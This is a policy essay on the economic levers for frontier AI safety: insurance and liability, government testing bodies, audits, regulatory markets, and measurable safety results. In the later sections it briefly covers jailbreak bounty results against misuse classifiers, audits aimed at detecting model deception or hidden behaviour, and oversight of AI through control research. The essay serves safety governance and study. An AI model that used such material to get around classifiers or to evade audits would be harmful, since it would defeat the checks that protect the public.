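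Insurers had too little data because companies did not have to report most attacks and preferred not to. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

Insurers also couldn't tell which customers were secure. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A more thorough inspection would have cost more and might have driven customers to a less demanding competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent $1 million on better security would often pay the same premium as before.

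Insurers learned less than officials had hoped, even from claims. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation after an attack. Those lawyers may not want a written record of which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use it in court. Having no record protects the insurer and its customer from a lawsuit but makes it harder to prevent the next attack.

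Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for AI insurers. Few AI incidents become public, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and most insurers don't employ people who could examine a frontier model. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that governments require reports, tests and audits directly instead of waiting for insurers to require them.

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to measure how careful each developer is, but he thinks they can still be useful. They can require particular safeguards, as they did with multi-factor authentication. A premium based on a developer's size also makes it more expensive to deploy AI widely, which could slow a developer that is expanding too fast even if it doesn't make the developer more careful. He adds that a government agency would also struggle to measure the risk.

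Trout also defends cyber insurers' record on pricing. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums that year. He attributes the later surge in claims mainly to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work.

That defence doesn't answer the main criticism, because an insurer can profit steadily by charging large companies more than small ones without making any of them safer. The stronger reply is that insurers' conditions spread useful protections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. But that safeguard was already well understood and easy to ask for, and neither side has measured how many attacks those conditions prevented.

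The comparison probably works best for the theft of model weights and for criminal misuse, where a developer faces opponents who adapt. Nuclear insurance may be a better guide to accidents, such as an AI agent damaging another company's systems without being told to. To protect weights, insurers could at least ask for the encryption and access controls they already know from cyber insurance. They are much less likely to require an interpretability-based audit, because they would have no record of whether it prevents losses.

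### The market in late 2026

Most insurers have not yet decided what to do about AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports, citing the insurance broker Aon, that more than 90 percent of the AI risks insurers cover are "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them. Silent cover is bad for safety because the insurer may have to pay for an AI accident without having charged for the risk or asked for any precautions.

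Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI instead. Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, published a set of optional exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, the ordinary policy that covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property. Three of them cover different ground:

| Form | What the insurer can exclude when generative AI is the cause |
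|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Harms such as defamation, but not physical harm |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under a separate policy for products and completed work |

National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* and AI Central's *The coverage gap* describe the forms. Carrier Management (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. By April 2026, regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

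Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions by mid-2026. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes in more detail what seems to be the same count, by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage. It found 4,078 records by the end of July, of which 2,369 were already in force. These are state-level records, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states would apparently appear 40 times.

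Filing an exclusion also doesn't mean that an insurer is using it. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the insurance industry as "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion doesn't reward careful companies over careless ones, but it removes moral hazard. A company that has to pay for its own AI accidents has more reason to prevent them than one with silent cover, as long as it can pay and knows that those accidents are no longer insured.

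### Can developers buy enough insurance?

Frontier developers have ordinary business insurance, but these policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Specialist AI insurance is available only in small amounts. Munich Re offers up to $50 million to cover errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth" in the amounts the largest developers would buy, which he put at billions of dollars.

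Anthropic gave investors a similar warning before selling its shares to the public. Its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review, says that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to provide matching cover. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but insurers agree with Anthropic about this one.

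With a $50 million policy, an insurer can offer the invented developer very little compared with the $60 million adoption gap for the hidden-behaviour audit. If the audit cuts the yearly chance of a full loss from 4 percent to 2 percent, expected claims fall by $1 million a year, which justifies lowering the premium by about as much. The saving could be nearer $2 million, because insurers usually aim to pay out only about half of their premiums in claims.

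Better pricing can't solve this. Even if the audit prevented an otherwise certain loss, expected claims would fall by only $50 million, which is less than the gap. An insurer has no reason to reward a developer for preventing harm above the policy's limit, since somebody else would pay for that harm.

| Policy limit | Fall in expected claims if the chance of a full loss drops from 4% to 2% | If it drops from 1% to 0.5% |
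|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| $500 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| $2 billion | $40 million | $10 million |
| $3 billion | $60 million | $15 million |

The last column matters because very large losses are rarer than moderate ones. A developer with a 4 percent chance of losing $50 million probably has a much smaller chance of losing $3 billion, so raising the limit sixtyfold will raise the insurer's influence less than sixtyfold.

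Insurers also look less closely when coverage limits are low. Trout's contacts say insurers start to pay special attention at $100 million, twice the size of Munich Re's $50 million policy. Insurers often test a model with simulations before covering it, which amounts to a basic audit. But these tests estimate how often the model makes errors, so they are unlikely to reveal how well the developer protects its weights.

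An insurer might have more influence by refusing cover than by changing the price. Trout says that large businesses practically require their AI suppliers to have general liability and cyber insurance. Suppose the invented developer would lose $600 million a year in profit from these customers without these policies. A safeguard that cut the chance of losing its cover by 10 percentage points would then be worth $60 million, enough to close the gap. This would work only if most insurers insisted on the same safeguard, which is harder because they compete for customers.

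Insurers could also apply pressure through directors' insurance. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that they could use a safety problem reported inside a company as a reason not to cover its executives against lawsuits. This could help enforce the voluntary White House Accord, but it could also discourage executives from asking staff to report problems.

### Insuring the businesses that use AI

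Much of the new insurance is for businesses that use AI, not for companies that develop the models. In March 2026 HSB, part of Munich Re, began selling AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized businesses. HSB gives the example of a chatbot that writes faulty instructions for installing an appliance, which then floods a customer's home. The insurer QBE offers cover for fines under the EU AI Act to businesses that can show they follow the Act's governance rules.

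These policies may cover less than they appear to. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain a frontier model's answers, so an insurer could use that exclusion to reject many claims.

Insurance for users can affect a developer indirectly, if insurers charge less when a business uses a safer model. If 20,000 businesses each pay $5,000 a year for AI cover and get 10 percent off for using the invented developer's model, together they save $10 million a year. The developer could capture some of that saving by charging higher fees. But the insurers would reward models that lead to fewer faulty answers and copyright disputes, which customers already care about. They would have little reason to reward protection against a stranger using the model to make a weapon.

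AIUC sells insurance together with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. According to a note in Transformer, co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and co-founder Rajiv Dattani is on the board of METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. These links to frontier AI could give AIUC expertise that most insurers lack. They are also a reason for someone independent to check the standard, because a company that sells both audits and insurance gains customers by making the audit easy to pass, although it loses money if it then insures unsafe products.

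The insurers' biggest worry about business users is that thousands of them depend on the same few models. An executive at Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. An insurer with 5,000 customers using one model, each with a $1 million policy, could owe $5 billion. That insurer would have good reason to ask the developer for safety tests, but the developer is not its customer and could refuse. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to build up like this across different kinds of insurance.

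### Would compulsory cover work?

Trout proposes requiring a few frontier developers to insure themselves against specified catastrophes, with limits of at least $2 billion each. Insurers couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and they would need a strong financial rating. A developer couldn't use a captive (an insurer that it owns and that covers only the developer), because a captive would have no independent view of the risk.

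He contrasts this with a broader law that would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would probably sell those policies, but they would exclude catastrophes if they could and do little to inspect each customer. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. The law would make insurance more common without improving safety much.

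The narrow scheme would need government help to start. From talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, whereas cyber insurance typically costs at most 0.5 percent. He expects no offers much above $500 million. He would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers didn't. Developers would probably prefer the mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers as inspectors.

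A mutual this small would have trouble spreading its risk. If five developers each had a $2 billion policy and a 4 percent yearly chance of a full loss, the mutual would expect to pay $400 million a year. Even if it collected twice that in premiums, a single full loss would use up two and a half years of premiums, and the chance of at least one in the first year would be about 18 percent. The mutual would need a large reserve or outside backing from the start.

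Developers may also be less willing to inspect each other than nuclear operators were. American electricity companies mostly served separate areas, so they risked losing few customers by sharing safety information. An engineer on loan from one frontier developer could learn a rival's most valuable secrets during an inspection. Specialist staff who work only for the mutual would reduce that problem, but the mutual would have to hire them from the same small group of experts.

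Compulsory insurance would still make an overconfident developer pay for the risk every year. The hypothetical developer would owe a premium of $160 million a year, or 8 percent of a $2 billion limit. If the insurer halved the premium in return for the audit, the $80 million saving would more than close the gap. The insurer would need to know that the audit works before offering this discount, and the scheme does not guarantee that it will know.

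### What clearer liability would change

Insurance depends on liability, because a developer that doesn't have to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. The Institute for Law & AI made this objection in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), after the group suggested that insurance alone could make developers bear the cost of accidents. Governments have been reluctant to expand liability. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made some developers liable for harm, and the EU dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

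Most claims against developers would currently depend on showing negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for the harm its model caused however careful it had been. Trout prefers strict liability for catastrophes, partly because it gives insurers more reason to spend money on preventing accidents. In a negligence case, an insurer can avoid paying by hiring better lawyers or making sure its customer looks careful on paper, but those tactics achieve less under strict liability.

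He would also make the developer the only party liable, so that one accident wouldn't lead to claims against the cloud company, the business using the model and all their insurers. He would cap the developer's liability so that insurers could calculate the most they might lose. He suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would do little to make a developer more careful.

Negligence law can still create demand for a safeguard before most developers use it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court held that the owner had been careless because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. A court could apply the same reasoning to a $2 million evaluation that would have prevented a billion-dollar accident.

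Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the public worse off. Many victims already have health or other insurance, and the developer's policy would cover the same injuries. Customers would pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices. His objection is strongest for common injuries and weaker against Trout's narrower proposal, because people's own policies would probably not cover most of the damage from an AI catastrophe.

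Very large harms are a problem for any liability rule. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, the developer has no financial reason to prevent an even worse one. The article proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses. They would have an effect only if courts awarded them in smaller cases, when the developer could still pay.

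For harm that a developer can afford to pay for, liability is a far stronger incentive than a $50 million insurance policy. An audit that lowered the yearly chance of a $20 billion judgment by 0.3 percentage points would be worth $60 million to an uninsured developer. But the developer would have to believe that the audit made that much difference, and nobody has the accident records to show it. Schwarcz and Wolff support California's reporting rules partly because insurers can't offer discounts for safeguards until someone collects evidence about which ones work.

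## Can public testing bodies and audits create demand?

Insurers can't reward a safeguard until someone shows that it works, and government testing bodies collect some of that evidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models before release, with the developers' agreement. Neither can order a developer to change a model, but a testing body can create demand for safety techniques in four ways:

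- It buys or commissions evaluation tools, which makes it a customer.
- It finds faults, and developers fix them.
- It publishes results, and buyers prefer the models that did well.
- Its approval becomes a condition of releasing or selling a model.

### Tools and grants

A testing body needs secret test questions, software to run them, and people good at getting dangerous answers out of a model. If it hires outside companies to provide these, those companies gain a customer other than the developers.

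Public testing bodies have small budgets, though. CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article says the UK institute has nearly $90 million in funding, almost six times as much as CAISI, and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's.

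Much of the outside work the UK institute pays for is research. Its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, gives grants for work on keeping AI systems under control. This is technology-push funding, and it gives developers no new reason to use the results. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which makes testing cheaper for everyone but makes it harder for companies to sell similar products.

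CAISI's agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for federal agencies is closer to demand-pull, since the agencies are potential buyers. But CAISI seems to supply the tests itself, so the agreement creates little demand for private evaluators.

### Faults that developers fix

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that it can measure what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements, so all five major US developers were taking part (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree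 to let US government test AI models*).

Some findings have led to stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI said it had taken one business day to fix weaknesses that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had improved its protection against biological misuse after reports from the UK institute. Anthropic said it had restructured some of its safeguards in response to the two institutes' work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the institutes' tests as evidence that outsiders can find problems that developers then fix before release.

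The UK institute has recently been more visible than CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't publish.

A test or audit finding can create demand by changing what managers believe. Suppose a fix costs $5 million, and managers think a flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing their company a $200 million loss. The fix is worth only $2 million to them. If a tester's finding raises their estimate to 10 percent, the fix is worth $20 million and they pay for it. This works well when managers have underestimated a risk to their company, but does much less when they already know about a danger and the harm would fall on people outside the company.

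Free public testing might also reduce demand for private evaluators. A developer that would have paid $2 million for an outside evaluation may decide that the government's is enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest that demand for safeguards would rise, because developers who anticipate an independent review will invest in them earlier. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### What crash-test ratings did

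The US car-safety regulator began publishing comparative crash-test results in 1979, when every new car sold in the country already had to pass a legal crash test. The new test ran cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, five miles per hour faster than the legal test, so buyers could see differences between cars that all met the law. The regulator later converted the results into star ratings.

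Euro NCAP, a similar European programme, published its first ratings in 1997. The Rover 100, an ageing small car, did very badly, and Rover stopped making it within a year. Carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did a few months later.

The ratings do reflect how well cars protect drivers in real crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, runs its own tests and has compared the results with actual crashes. Drivers of cars it rated "good" were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars it rated "poor". It is harder to tell how much publishing the results improved cars, because legal standards and airbags were changing too. It is also unclear how many buyers chose a different car because of a rating, and carmakers may have responded mainly to the fear of bad publicity.

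Carmakers also sometimes improved little beyond what the testers measured. In 2012 the insurers' institute added a crash test that hits the front corner on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating on that side.

Pedestrians benefited later than drivers. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection separately until 2009, and for years many cars did poorly on it while protection for the people inside improved quickly. Euro NCAP then made the pedestrian score part of the overall rating, so a carmaker that ignored pedestrians could lose its fifth star.

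Published AI ratings would probably have the same weakness, because customers would pay more attention to how often a model invents facts than to how reliably it refuses to help a terrorist. A single rating that combined the two could make a developer lose customers over a weak misuse classifier, as long as buyers paid attention to the overall score.

Published results would not need to sway many customers. The hypothetical developer needs another $60 million a year in profit to justify its audit for hidden behaviour. At a 40 percent margin, that is the profit on $150 million of sales, or 0.3 percent of its turnover. If published results shifted that share of its sales, they would give it as much incentive to run the audit as a strictly enforced condition on most of its federal contracts.

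AI tests are much less settled than crash tests. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act, even when they book a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. In October the UK institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate frontier models (Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). This guidance could help evaluators agree on methods.

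### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its model assessments, which gave buyers at least a little to compare. That ended in June 2026, when National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing them while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally.

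Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had already removed the announcement of the May agreements from its website within a week of publishing it. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still wasn't publishing and had no permanent director.

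OpenAI and some other developers lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. They may prefer a civilian tester they know to a security agency that could delay their releases. When the government keeps test results secret, a developer that does well also loses a chance to prove it.

### The classified benchmark

President Trump signed the new order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

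1. Officials design a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision.
3. If the model crosses it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

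The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which could happen well before its public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. The order also states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

The benchmark measures a model's ability to do harm, and nothing in the order improves a developer's result for having stronger safeguards. The benchmark could create some demand for dangerous-capability evaluations, because developers will want to predict whether a model will cross the threshold. But they can't copy a classified test, so their own evaluations may produce different results.

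A 30-day delay would postpone slightly more revenue than the four weeks of testing in the EU's Code, unless the government tested the model while the developer was still testing it internally.

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and arranged to discuss it with companies that week. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

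The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. Customers can't favor developers for taking part in the scheme if neither the participants nor the results are public.

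### When approval becomes a condition

In the title of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order voluntary in form but "with mandatory implications". The administration soon showed why a developer might hesitate to refuse. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline for a time, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

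The power to delay a release creates a much stronger incentive than a government contract. If the hypothetical developer missed three months of sales from its new model, at a 40 percent margin, it would lose $500 million in profit. Its audit would close the $60 million gap if it cut the chance of that loss by 12 percentage points.

However, this works only if better safeguards make the government less likely to block a model. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president mattered more. A developer that expects such decisions to depend on politics has more reason to spend money on lobbying than on an audit.

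OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed something more predictable. OpenAI's blueprint, published on the day Trump signed the order, would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model that failed, or withdraw one already in use, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Khan (2026) compares the two plans in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and calls them sharply different on this point.

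Anthropic's version would create far more demand than OpenAI's for safeguards that affect the test result. OpenAI's would mainly create demand for the evaluation itself, though a developer that released a model after a bad result would struggle to defend itself in court if the model then caused harm.

### Can the testers keep up?

Khan points out that under a plan like OpenAI's, the test binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and one team needs a month to test each model. Two teams could handle that if the models arrived at regular intervals. But competing developers often release models close together, and if three submitted models in the same week, at least one model would reach its deadline without a proper test.

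CAISI completed about 40 evaluations in less than two years. At its current budget, it could have spent at most about $500,000 on each, even if it had done nothing else. The experts it needs are rare and can earn far more at the companies it tests.

A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but it is unlikely to pass in this Congress. A narrower bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. The legal basis might matter as much as the money, because evaluators and developers are unlikely to rely on an office that the White House can silence in a week.

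### Can the testers stay independent?

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months. Officials later asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress CAISI's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

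The UK institute is close to its government too. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. These ties seem to have helped it influence other departments, but they would become a problem if the government wanted a developer's investment and the institute had found something embarrassing.

Another criticism of the executive order is that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides who crosses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The government funds these centres and restricts their outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They also have secure buildings and staff with experience of classified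 work. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

### Private auditors and levels of assurance

Private auditors could add capacity that governments lack. Brundage and colleagues want them to use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge developers' practices against outside standards. That information could include a model's internal computations, records of how it was trained and interviews with staff. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, or for the insurer AIUC. They would gain from a larger market for audits, but they also know what current audits miss.

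The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that a buyer can tell how much an audit proves:

| Level | What it involves | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the developer provides and mostly covering a particular system | Yes |
| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the developer's word, and a look at the whole company | A near-term goal |
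| 3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checking | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough checking to rule out serious deception by the developer | Not yet |

The authors recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced.

The word "audit" covers all of these levels, so if a law or contract requires only an audit, a developer will buy the cheapest kind that qualifies. Specifying a level would prevent that. It would also give researchers a reason to work on the methods that levels 3 and 4 need, if they believed someone would eventually require them. Interpretability-based audits could help examiners detect deception, so their best market is probably at the higher levels.

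An audit also goes out of date. A developer can change its model, its filters or its staff within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. Automated checks would detect changes that break those conditions. Auditing would then be a continuing service rather than an occasional sale, which is better for an auditor trying to keep skilled staff.

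Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their purchasing terms, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require explicit insurance for AI risks. But they don't rely on purchasing alone, and they stress that audits need meaningful standards that developers have strong incentives to meet. The example of the invented developer supports their caution about purchasing, since its $80 million of federal profit would pay for a $20 million audit but not for every expensive safeguard that the audit found lacking.

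Another problem with voluntary audits is that a developer that pays for one and delays a release to fix what it finds can lose business to a competitor that does neither. It may win some back if customers can see the results. Otherwise, competition pushes developers toward the standards of the least careful company. Illinois will avoid this from 2028 by requiring every large developer to hire an auditor, but the auditor will check only compliance with the law and the developer's own plan.

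### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If five developers each spent $20 million a year on audits, the market would be worth $100 million a year. An auditor with two of those customers would lose half its income if it upset one of them, and few other developers could replace that customer.

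A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can affect what they report. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

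The same arrangement could work for AI, with developers paying into a fund and an independent body choosing the auditor. But AI auditors would be harder to check. The Gujarat inspectors could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, while repeating an audit of a frontier developer's security would take months, and the two teams might disagree for good reasons.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving to or from jobs with developers. They also propose a supervisory body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. These measures would make leniency riskier for auditors, but the developer would still choose its auditor.

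Khan suggests that governments could avoid the problem by doing the assessments themselves. She argues that because the US has only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. CAISI's experience in 2026 weakens the claim that such a team would be more independent, at least from politicians. Private auditors and a public testing body have different weaknesses, so a developer would find it harder to influence both than to influence either one.

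### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea of regulatory markets, which would give private regulators guaranteed customers. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that let its customers miss the government's targets.

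This creates demand for methods that don't exist yet, because a regulator that invents a better test can sell it immediately. But developers may choose the regulator with the weakest requirements. Bova and colleagues used their game-theory model to study how the government should pay regulators to prevent this.

One obvious scheme is to pay a bounty to each regulator that catches a developer behaving unsafely. This can easily fail, because developers learn how carefully their regulator checks. Suppose careful checking costs a regulator $2 million a year and the bounty is $10 million. Developers behave safely under a careful regulator, so it catches nobody and loses $2 million, while those under a lax regulator cut corners, but it doesn't notice and breaks even. Careful regulators earn less, so they stop checking carefully or go out of business.

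Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators all the time, except when the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If the payment is $10 million and the government discovers half of these failures, the results change:

| Payment scheme | Careful regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching unsafe behaviour | −$2 million | $0 |
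| Payment unless the government finds a missed failure | $8 million | $5 million |

The careful regulator now does better than the lax one, even though it never catches anyone. With these invented figures, this holds only if the government discovers more than one in five of the failures that lax regulators miss.

The Great American AI Act draft comes closest to this in the US. It would have CAISI license and oversee independent organisations that audit models. Frontier developers would have to have a licensed auditor, but they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. CAISI would need enough staff to recheck some of the auditors' work, because its oversight would do little to deter careless audits if it couldn't find what the auditors missed.

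## Can a safety result be specified well enough to require or to pay for?

Rules, contracts and prizes for safety all depend on a test that a safe system passes and an unsafe one fails. Licensed auditors need such a test too. Process requirements check paperwork instead of the system, so an unsafe system can still meet them.

No test is perfect, and a poor one makes safety more expensive to buy. After its $40 million benefit, the invented developer's audit for hidden behaviour costs it $60 million a year. Suppose the developer could instead pay $5 million for a superficial audit that finds nothing. The reward for passing might be a prize, the profit on a contract or a fine avoided. The developer will choose the real audit only if:

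reward ≥ extra cost of the real audit ÷ (chance that the real audit passes − chance that the superficial one passes)

The extra cost is $55 million. If the real audit passes 95 percent of the time, the reward needed depends on how often the test is fooled:

| Chance that the superficial audit passes | Smallest reward that makes the real audit worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | $65 million |
| 60% | $157 million |
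| 90% | $1.1 billion |
| 95% | No reward is large enough |

### Which results can be measured?

Misuse classifiers have some of the most precise results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers earned bounties for finding ways around them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

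Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on its replacement. The rate halved, but the numbers are small. If the new design had been no better, testers would have expected about four vulnerabilities and would have found two or fewer roughly a fifth of the time. A third design had five in 569,000 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely. A regulator that set a pass mark would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to tell a good classifier from a mediocre one.

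The result also depends on who does the testing. No bounty hunter got the third design to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail with a single attack. But experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks that worked across most questions. The same classifier could therefore pass one test and fail another, so a contract would have to specify the testers' skill, tools and time.

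In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, no one found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. That version flagged 0.05 percent of real conversations. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing power than the model alone. Anthropic's own staff ran the tests and reported these figures. If the invented developer lost sales in proportion to the conversations it blocked, switching from the earlier version to the final one would reduce its yearly loss from $190 million to $25 million.

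Other techniques are harder to specify. In *AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 essay, Delaney asks which safety problems would suit a prize. Delaney is most optimistic about ways to verify how people use AI chips, because engineers can write a detailed specification for a device, such as one that would let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones. Delaney doubts that anyone could write a similar specification for making an AI system share human values.

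The five example techniques differ just as much:

| Technique | Can the result be measured? | Can outsiders verify it? | Cost to the developer | Suppliers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Yes, as successful attacks and needless refusals | Partly, since refusals in real use require the developer's data | Low and falling | Mostly the developers' own teams | Cunningham and colleagues |
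| Protection of model weights | Controls can be listed, but resistance to theft is an estimate | Only with inside access | Hard to judge from outside | Ordinary security companies for parts such as encryption | Wang and colleagues; Samwald and colleagues |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Partly, since a low score may mean weak testers | Yes, with access to the model | At least 20 business days of testing for most risks under the EU's Code | A few, such as METR and Apollo Research | Samwald and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues |
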